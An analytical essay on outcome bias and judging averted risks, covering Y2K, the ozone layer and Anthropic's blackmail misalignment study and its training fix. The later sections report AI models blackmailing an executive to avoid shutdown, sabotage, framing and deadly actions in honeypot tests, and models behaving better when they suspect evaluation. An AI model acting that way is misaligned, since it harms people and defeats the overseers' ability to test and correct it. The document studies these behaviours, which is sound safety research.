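People rate a decision more favorably after a good outcome even when the decision didn't cause it. Lewis and Simmons showed this in *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020) with 403 online participants and an imaginary raffle for a $200 gift card. The raffle had 100 numbers. Participants imagined holding either numbers 1 to 60 or numbers 1 to 30, and paying $10 for ten more. The winning number was always 50, so the purchase didn't change whether anyone won. Those with 60 numbers would have won anyway, and those with 30 lost even with the extra ten. Even so, participants who won rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 on average, and those who lost rated it 3.18. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this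 kind.

People also seem to anticipate this credit when deciding what to pay for. Lewis and Simmons model a person's willingness to invest in better odds as a weighted average of two amounts:

(1 − w) × (gain in expected value) + w × (final expected value)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about the likely result relative to the improvement. Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is then worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Raising it from 10% to 20% is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20, although the improvement is the same.

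In one study, 422 people considered realistic choices about whether to act to improve the odds of a good outcome, including some about avoiding a loss. For example, they considered whether a company should pay for a lobbying campaign that would cut the risk of a harmful regulation from 96% to 81% or, in another version, from 19% to 4%. Across the scenarios about avoiding failure, the odds of choosing to act were about 1.6 times as high when the chances of avoiding it were already good. If the same holds for people who receive warnings, they will be more willing to nearly eliminate a small risk than to reduce a large one by the same number of percentage points.

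The raffle and dam results seem to conflict because the participants were answering different questions. Lewis and Simmons asked how good a decision was, and participants rated it higher after a win. Kominsky and colleagues asked whether a response was too little or too much, and participants' answers shifted toward "too little" when there was a disaster. People could therefore rate the town's decision to rebuild its dam as good and still consider it excessive.

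A fix can help the reputation of the person who made it and hurt the reputation of the person who gave the warning. Outcome bias favors the fixer, because things went well after the fix. The predicted event did not occur, so an onlooker who forgets the fix will count the warning as a miss. This contrast is an inference from separate experiments, because nobody in these studies judged both people in the same story. Fixers also get no credit from people who never learn of the fix, as voters' indifference to preparedness illustrates.

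*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations learn less from near misses, in which chance helped to avert a failure, than from obvious failures, because managers count near misses as successes. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines the same problem to explain why people are so often unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. According to *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, some people see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability and others as a sign of resilience, and the two readings can lead to quite different precautions. Near misses differ from the prevention paradox because they involve no fix, but in both cases people have to judge whether they narrowly escaped harm or were never in danger.

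### What carries over to AI findings

None of these experiments involved AI, and the dam is only a partial match for a retrained model. Displacing half a town is an obvious burden, and much of what participants called overreaction may have been dislike of that burden. Most users never notice when a model is retrained, so they have less reason to call the fix excessive, and the result may carry over poorly to ordinary retraining. It should carry over better to fixes that users do notice, such as a delayed release or a model that starts refusing legitimate requests.

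Readers who doubt a misalignment demonstration doubt that the model would have caused harm, or sometimes that the experiment showed anything at all. The experiments also didn't measure this kind of doubt, because Kominsky and colleagues never asked participants whether the dam had really been in danger. Participants could have fully believed in the cracks and still thought the construction excessive. The finding about misremembered forecasts is closer, but it concerns a year without terrorism, when people couldn't tell whether anyone had prevented an attack.

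The point about visibility probably applies to AI alignment too, since the public can see a levee being built but not a change to a model's weights. If voters overlook federal projects in their own counties, users are unlikely to credit a developer or researcher for a training change they have never heard of.

An AI developer who has kept the earlier model can test it beside the fixed one, while the town with the dam can't rerun the winter without the repair. That comparison makes the link between fix and outcome explicit, which made participants more favorable to a successful precaution. It also shows people what would have happened without the fix, at least within the test scenario, while the third dam experiment only told them. These experiments don't establish whether showing people works better than telling them.

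Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show participants a real misalignment demonstration, tell some of them that the developer has since fixed the behavior, and show part of that group the old and new models' results side by side. They would then ask participants how likely it is that the original model would have caused harm and, separately, how much credit the developer and the people who raised the alarm each deserve.

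## Y2K and the ozone layer: what would have happened without the fix

People acted on warnings about Y2K and the ozone layer, and neither predicted disaster happened. People still disagree about what would have happened without the Y2K fixes, but scientists have calculated what would have happened to the ozone layer, and separate models give similar answers. The difference comes mostly from what people had measured before the fix and what they could test without relying on the outcome.

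### The fault and the repair

Programs that store years as two digits can go wrong when they sort records by date, check which of two dates is earlier, or count the days between them, if one date falls in 1999 and the other in 2000. A bank card issued in 97 that expires in 00 seems to have expired 97 years before the bank issued it. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work, describes related faults in his public lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The clocks in some PCs jumped back to 1980 or 1994. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and others didn't know that 2000 was a leap year.

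Programmers fixed programs by expanding every year to four digits, or by "windowing", which left two digits in the data and changed the program to interpret 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019. Many companies replaced their whole systems instead. The US Commerce Department estimated that the American government and American businesses spent about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates are much less certain. On 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort, estimated the total at $200 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Other estimates went as high as $500 billion.

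The best evidence that the fault was real comes from tests that set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems, because they showed what those systems would have done without the fix. When Chrysler did this at one of its assembly plants in 1997, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear utility tried it on a reactor's computers, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. Visa found that about a tenth of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

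Testing also showed that some of the warnings were far too strong. Much of the alarm concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside elevators, pumps and industrial equipment. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%, according to the official American post-mortem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. That is at least two thousand times lower. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a problem with 2000. Even a chip that failed a test might have done little harm. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, noted that a "failure" in electricity and telephone systems often meant incorrect management information rather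 than interrupted service.

Some systems did break in January 2000, mostly in trivial ways. A video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a rental that appeared to be a century overdue. A few failures were serious. Software used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, including women at high risk who were told they needed no further tests. Repairs caused some failures. By Thomas's account, a botched fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

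### How Y2K came to look like a hoax

By the middle of January 2000, The Harvard Crimson (2000), a student newspaper, was already defending the Y2K repairs against the "many" who "now decry the media hype". John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand, recalls in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that the IPA, an Australian think tank, began commenting on Y2K on 15 January. He says that, as far as he noticed, people who were sceptical about global warming had mostly gone along with the repairs, and cited Y2K as a false alarm only after the date had passed quietly.

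The public saw few of the failures. Companies had no reason to announce a problem they could fix in an hour, and governments kept quiet too. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Surveys before the rollover had found that more than 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them.

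Extreme predictions also made the real failures look small. Koskinen says in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that some of the January glitches would normally have been big news, but people had been expecting the end of the world. Official forecasts had become much calmer by then. In 1998, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had thought significant short-term economic damage was likely. The Commerce Department wrote in November 1999 that glitches at the least prepared organizations, such as smaller businesses, would probably be limited and easy to fix, and the international center had been predicting few serious disruptions since September. The quiet New Year roughly matched these later forecasts, but people who remembered the books about the collapse of civilization concluded that the experts had been badly wrong.

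The "hoax" accusation also had some truth to it. Thomas, who defends the repairs, says that many suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

### The sceptical case

Quiggin (2005), a sceptic of the Y2K effort, accepts in *The Y2K scare* that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems and that a few critical systems needed fixing in advance. But he argues that most of the money was wasted, because the sensible policy for nearly everything else was "fix on failure", which means waiting for a program to go wrong and then repairing it, as people do with other bugs.

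His main evidence is that countries that did little to prepare suffered no serious disruption, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that did nothing. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Most of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, as did poorer countries elsewhere. A British group advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate nonessential embassy staff from some unprepared countries.

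This is the comparison case described earlier, in which a quiet outcome should count heavily against a warning. Quiggin was not satisfied with the official explanations for the lack of trouble. The American government's Y2K council suggested that small firms had fixed their problems too quickly for anyone to hear about them. He points out that this would mean fixing systems only after they failed had worked. Officials also suggested that less advanced countries depended less on computers. He accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, if the standard account was right, countries with more old mainframe software should have had more trouble.

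Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the deadline, because many programs look ahead and many organizations started their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he reasons that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. This is a good argument, and he published his doubts by September 1999, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. But by 1999 large organizations had spent years repairing their most important systems, which weakens it. Quiggin says that some of those that passed into the new financial year safely were poorly prepared, but he doesn't say how many or how much they depended on dates.

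He argues that few people objected because managers had little reason to. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for the money saved, but a lot of blame and possibly a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because people could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. These incentives could lead a large organization to overspend without anyone lying, but they don't show that it did, because they would have been the same if the danger had been severe.

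### Whether other people's repairs protected the unprepared

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and the small firms were not really unprepared, because other people's work had reached them. If they are right, this is a case of spillover, and the quiet in those places is much weaker evidence against the warning. Unlike many such claims, this one comes with specific mechanisms:

- **Suppliers' corrections.** A company that sold the same program in fifty countries had to repair it only once.
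- **Shared test results.** Early starters had checked power stations, telephone exchanges and elevators, and had found that serious risks were confined to a small number of situations. Late starters could go straight to those.
- **Cheaper tools.** In 1996, repairing mainframe software cost $1 to $2 a line, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998. Automated tools cut the cost to a few cents.
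- **Multinational companies.** Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find flaws and paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* (2000), a press report.

The clearest sign that suppliers' corrections mattered comes from customers who didn't install them. Some merchants who had ignored a free upgrade to their payment software charged their customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting program. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and elevators in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. The Senate committee lists all three cases, though it could not verify each incident itself. The cases come close to a controlled comparison, since other customers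 who had corrected the same product did not report the same trouble.

Thomas's lecture includes a cleaner example, a leap-year fault. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, control software at an aluminum plant subtracted 366 from 366. The program could only handle a positive result, so it shut down the plant, which damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time to override the system manually. An observer who knew only about Tasmania would have seen a warning and some hurried work, but no failure.

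Suppliers' corrections can't explain everything, however, because no supplier could repair a program that a bank or ministry had written for itself, and Italy must have had many of those. Some of them failed. Systems in the courts of Naples and Venice broke down, a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and about 20 small towns reported problems. In Russia, a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the far east without heat. In South Korea, which sceptics also cite, about 900 families lost their heating and a court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900. These were nuisances that local staff dealt with, much as Quiggin would have expected. They don't show what would have happened if suppliers had also done nothing and thousands of organizations had needed the same programmers in the same week.

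Spending figures offer limited evidence for either side. The international center compared countries by dividing their 1999 spending by the number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. The United States spent $195 per line and Italy spent $97, which suggests that Italy did far more than "little or nothing". But Americans had started years earlier. The same market research firm that supplied the 1999 figures put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the United States outspent it per line by about eight to one rather than two to one.

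Quiggin rejects the spillover argument for two reasons. First, if the job really required checking vast numbers of individual devices, late starters could not have benefited from others' work. He is right about the official campaign, which had people checking fax machines and microwave ovens. But the early starters' main discovery was that most devices did not need checking, and they could pass that on. Second, he argues that if waiting worked for Italy, Australia should have waited too. This is a strong objection to Australia's spending, which the government put at A$12 billion, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because some countries had to make the repairs before others could copy them.

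Spillover therefore weakens the comparison with Italy, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody recorded which Italian systems ran corrected software and which were never at risk. The evidence indicates that the fault was real and would have stopped many individual systems, and that much of the checking of embedded chips was unnecessary. Whether the failures would have added up to a national emergency remains unknown. There is least evidence for the feared chain reaction, in which one failure sets off others across power, banking and telephones.

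Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Koskinen and the Senate committee were judging an effort they had led or promoted, Thomas had sold Y2K consulting, and Quiggin had predicted in print that little would happen. Governments could have paid for an independent evaluation, but the Australian government published a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits, and the American council's final report was about 30 pages long. The international center wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known." In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin also says that the issue will never be resolved, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

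### Why scientists can calculate the ozone damage

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, in a repeating cycle:

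Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else captures it. Chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory, without waiting for the ozone layer to thin.

Even so, the early forecasts were unreliable. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone, and by 1984 it had cut that estimate to between 2 and 4%. Then Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported measurements from the British research station at Halley Bay, where scientists had recorded ozone since 1957, before much CFC had accumulated in the stratosphere. The October average there had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard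 measure of ozone overhead, to below 200 by 1984, leaving a hole over Antarctica that no forecast had predicted.

Chemists found the missing step within a few years. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low. Some critics argued that volcanoes supplied the chlorine. Satellites later measured a buildup of hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, which CFCs should produce and volcanoes cannot explain.

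The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, originally required governments only to halve their use of the main CFCs. That would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating, but later amendments led to a nearly complete phase-out. Any estimate of what the fix achieved therefore has to include the amendments.

To simulate the "world avoided," researchers start with a computer model of the atmosphere that can reproduce observed ozone levels from actual CFC emissions. They then run the model again with the emissions they think would have occurred without the Montreal Protocol. The difference between the two runs is an estimate of the harm avoided.

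Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the polar losses last all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in summer at northern middle latitudes. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air there has become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, also found, using a different model, that the ozone layer collapses around the middle of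 the century. In their model, the cloud reactions speed up the collapse but are not necessary for it.

The least certain input is human behavior. Governments might well have acted later, once skin cancers increased or the hole spread over populated countries, and then production would not have grown by 3% a year for eight decades. The figures for 2065 describe a world in which nobody ever reacts, which is unlikely but useful as a reference point.

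*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) avoids most of this problem by stopping at 2013 and using observed weather. The researchers found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then. Ozone loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too. Estimating the health effects requires further assumptions about how people behave in the sun and how skin cancer develops. With those assumptions, *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues, 2013) estimates that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

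The models also predicted that, with the fix, chlorine in the stratosphere would peak and then slowly decline, and that ozone would then recover. Chlorine peaked around the end of the 1990s, and the Antarctic hole has since shown signs of shrinking, although its size varies a great deal from year to year. The 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

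Despite this, people still call the danger a scare, as Tabarrok's critic did in 2025. A good calculation of what would have happened without the fix settles the question only for people who know about it and trust the model.

### What makes a counterfactual recoverable

Ozone researchers could test each part of their causal model separately, including reaction rates in the laboratory and chlorine monoxide levels over Antarctica. Y2K engineers had an equally good model of a single program, which they could check by changing the clock. But they had no tested model of how thousands of small failures would combine, and the argument about whether civilization was in danger depended on that. The international center reviewed the evidence and concluded that infrastructure was more resilient than many had feared, because operators were used to keeping services running despite technical faults.

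The ozone record also showed harm growing before anybody fixed anything. Researchers could see the decline at Halley Bay, explain it, and then ask how far it would have continued. Y2K had a deadline but no comparable record of growing harm. Failures did build up during the 1990s as programs began to handle later dates, and a good count that separated repaired systems from unrepaired ones might have provided such a record, but companies mostly kept their failures quiet.

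The other way to estimate what would have happened without a fix is to look at cases the fix didn't reach. There are none for the ozone layer, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientists could still make an estimate because they understood the chemistry and knew the trend. For Y2K, there was neither a model of society-wide failure nor a clear trend, so the argument has to rest on Italy and the small firms, which may have benefited from other people's repairs.

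Y2K engineers could have made clean comparisons by copying a random sample of systems before repair, running the copies on isolated machines with the clock set forward, and publishing how many failed and how long each took to fix. This would have tested fix on failure directly, at least for single systems, for a tiny fraction of $100 billion. An AI developer can do something similar by keeping the model it had before a fix. The Y2K test would have revealed little about chain reactions between organizations unless someone had connected the copies and let them fail together.

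## The blackmail study, its fix and the failures found afterwards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an account of every stage of one AI warning: a misalignment demonstration in 2025, the training that removed the behavior, and a new search for failures in the summer of 2026. Anthropic wrote most of this record itself, including the judgment that the fix worked, so the results from two outside groups that tested one of the fixed models carry extra weight.

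### What the 2025 study tested

In the blackmail scenario, a model works as an assistant at a fictional company and can read and send email on its own. From the emails it learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him, though nobody suggests the threat to it. Researchers call a test like this a honeypot evaluation, because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

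In a study released in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers put sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers into simulated companies of this kind, according to VentureBeat. Claude Opus 4, then part of Anthropic's most capable model family, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Other scenarios gave models the chance to leak defense blueprints. Fortune (2025) reported that in the most extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced both replacement and a goal that conflicted with his agenda.

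Anthropic had described an earlier version of the blackmail test in May 2025 in the Claude 4 system card, the report on the models' testing that it published at their release. In that version, the engineer in charge of replacing the model was the one having the affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that it did not. So a threat to the model's existence was enough to produce the behavior without a conflict over goals.

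According to the system card, when Claude Opus 4 had options other than blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement, it strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision makers. The testers therefore built the scenario to allow only those two options. The 84% blackmail rate comes from that restricted scenario and is weak evidence of how often the model would choose blackmail if it had ordinary choices.

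Anthropic acknowledged these limits in a later system card. It called the settings artificial, said it had designed them to stress-test models, and described the result as an early signal of weaknesses in models that work with a lot of autonomy. It added that it had never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use. According to Fortune, the company thought that current models were not in a position to act out such scenarios, but that the autonomous agents AI companies were promising might be.

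The researchers therefore made the scenario claim, that these models behave this way in these tests, and a cautious version of the method claim, that current training leaves a weakness that could matter later. They did not make the harm claim for the models on sale in 2025. A reader who dismisses the study because Claude hasn't started blackmailing its users is rejecting a prediction the researchers never made.

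### Why the models blackmailed

Anthropic published its account of the fix in May 2026, as a short post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and as a longer technical report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. The researchers began by asking where the behavior came from. Researchers call the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text, pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

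1. The training for good behavior rewarded something bad by accident.
2. Training for other skills, such as coding, produced the behavior as a side effect.
3. The training for good behavior had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training for good behavior consisted of ordinary conversations with a user, in which the model had no tools. This had worked for models used mainly for chat, but in the blackmail scenario the model worked alone with an email account, a situation the training hardly covered. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It had probably learned that from science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

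In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the training for good behavior was partly tied to the character called Claude and had less effect when the model played another character. It still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behavior.

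The researchers also repeated a smaller version of Anthropic's training for good behavior on a smaller model. The rate of misbehavior fell only slightly and leveled off early. If the training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. Instead, the training seemed to teach the model little about this situation.

The most direct test was to change the model's expectations of how AIs behave in general. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented stories in which an AI acts well. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail or the kinds of temptation in the tests. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypot evaluations than a comparison model that had not been trained on the stories.

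This is good evidence that expectations from pretraining matter, but it doesn't prove that they caused the original failure, because a fix can work even when the problem had another cause. The evidence against the second explanation is weaker than the evidence against the first. Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for good answers. But their main experiment on this used rewards for harmless behavior, so it can't show much about what happens when the rewards are for finishing coding tasks.

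If the diagnosis is right, it supports the method claim. Other developers also pretrain on huge collections of human writing that include the same science fiction, and models from several companies failed the same test. Rose's example of a population of smokers would suggest a shared cause of this kind. However, Anthropic ran these experiments only on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently.

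### Training the behavior away

Four starting rates appear in Anthropic's accounts, and they come from different models and tests:

| Starting rate | Model | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in the earlier test, when the replacement shared the model's values |
| 96% | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in the 2025 study, at its highest |
| 65% | An experimental model, before the training on documents described below | Blackmail |
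| 22% | Claude Sonnet 4 | The average of three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for crimes |

A headline saying that training cut blackmail "from 96% to 3%" would be wrong, for example, because the 3% belongs with the 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the honeypot evaluations, in which an assistant with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

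They then changed how the assistant explained itself in the training examples. When generating the responses, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as telling the model to weigh its uncertainty, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. The assistant had also behaved properly in the earlier examples, but often by just ignoring the chance to misbehave. In the new ones it more often discussed its ethical obligations and said why it would not take that chance. Training on the best version of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data, to about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

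The researchers didn't want to rely on this method because the training examples were so similar to the test. They looked for training data that was quite different from the test but still improved the result, which would be better evidence that the lesson carried over to new situations. The best they found was a set of conversations they call "difficult advice," in which the user has the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses do more without human approval, since attackers have been exploiting the delay in getting approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold itself, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

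Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. The report's introduction says the advice reduced the rate to zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%. Most of the benefit depended on the last step in producing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the values Anthropic wants it to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

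Those values come from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a detailed account of the values and behavior the company intends for the model. Kutasov and colleagues next taught models the constitution directly. They had Claude write large numbers of invented blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and stories that discussed the constitution or showed AIs living up to it, then trained models to predict this text, much as in pretraining. Models learned the constitution's contents better this way than from questions and answers in a chat. Training on a large collection that emphasized stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution does not directly mention scenarios like these.

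Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Their narrators described how a character set boundaries or kept its composure, on the theory that a model would learn how to make decisions as well as which actions were right. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether that content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well. The effect of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

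The researchers also tried a simpler change, adding tool descriptions to ordinary training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The assistant could use the tools but didn't need them. Models trained with these additions improved faster on the honeypot evaluations, by a small but significant amount.

Anthropic has applied the new methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

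### Why a near-zero score can mean less than it seems

A clean result on the original scenario can't show whether a correction extends beyond it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why that matters.

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypot examples and released it in 2025, before the company had the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only models Anthropic has released with that training. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company ran about 52,000 prompts from an expanded version of the blackmail suite, and that Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in two of them. Previous Claude models had often said blackmail was unethical and then decided it was justified this time. Sonnet 4.5 was far more likely to say it would never cross certain lines.

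The prompts behind the rate of two in 52,000 were variations on a few core scenarios. Running more variations gives a reliable measurement of how the model behaves in those scenarios, but not in scenarios outside the test.

To find out whether a fix works beyond the situations used in training, researchers need a held-out evaluation, a test that differs from anything in the training data. Anthropic uses an automated one, in which an AI investigator acts out hundreds of varied situations with the model and another AI grades the results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on honeypot examples greatly reduced misbehavior on the honeypot evaluations but did not reduce it on this broader test. The model trained on difficult advice did better on an older version of the broader test, despite training on far less data.

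The same pattern appeared in the released models. Even though its blackmail rate was near zero, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations far from its training. Its overall score for misaligned behavior on the automated test was still more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4's, but given the results for the experimental models, that improvement probably came mainly from other changes to its training.

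On their own, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail scores would suggest that e, the fraction of real harm that a fix prevents, was close to 1. The broader test suggests that e was much lower for the honeypot training by itself. Overestimating e is most harmful when the warning was about training methods in general, because most of the underlying weakness may remain after the model stops failing the test.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on a test also makes it less useful for detecting misbehavior. They think such training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's rules. But they regard the blackmail result as a sign of a much broader failure, so training on it risked stopping the blackmail without fixing its cause.

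The later models give better evidence because Anthropic did not train them on examples like the test. They scored zero on this held-out evaluation and also behaved better on the broad automated test. The researchers used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the 2025 study, so neither could have read about the scenario. But models with later pretraining data may have read the study or its press coverage, and might therefore recognize the test.

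### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. It weakens the evidence from any honeypot evaluation, because a model can pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test.

Sonnet 4.5 raised this suspicion unusually often. It refused or remarked that the situation was odd in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated test. In the UK government's AI Security Institute's own scenarios, an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

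Both groups also found better behavior. In the Institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. In Apollo's, it never engaged in strategic deception, while the comparison models did so in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. These are the only outside checks on the fixed model in Anthropic's record, and both groups had little time. The Institute also based its scenarios partly on Anthropic's. Apollo said it could not rule out that the low deception rate came at least partly from evaluation awareness, because in some tests the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

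Discarding the runs in which a model says it is being tested does not solve the problem, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, in which its researchers can identify patterns that correspond to particular ideas. Some of the patterns for fake or fictional content had grown stronger during training, notably on prompts similar to the honeypot examples. When the Institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could already recognize a test early in this stage of training, and that the training made it more inclined to think about whether it was in one.

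If so, the fix may have contributed to the doubt about whether it worked. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand where the tendency came from, but expects it is related to the added training on situations similar to the tests. A model trained on thousands of artificial temptations could learn both to resist temptation and to recognize when it is artificial.

The researchers then suppressed these internal patterns, which pushes the model toward treating a scenario as real. Misbehavior sometimes increased, mostly because the model went along with harmful requests rather than pursuing goals of its own. Even in the worst case it did not exceed the level of Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and in most cases it stayed below. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some but not all of the improvement over the older models. In a later experiment on the original blackmail scenario, the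 same kind of suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

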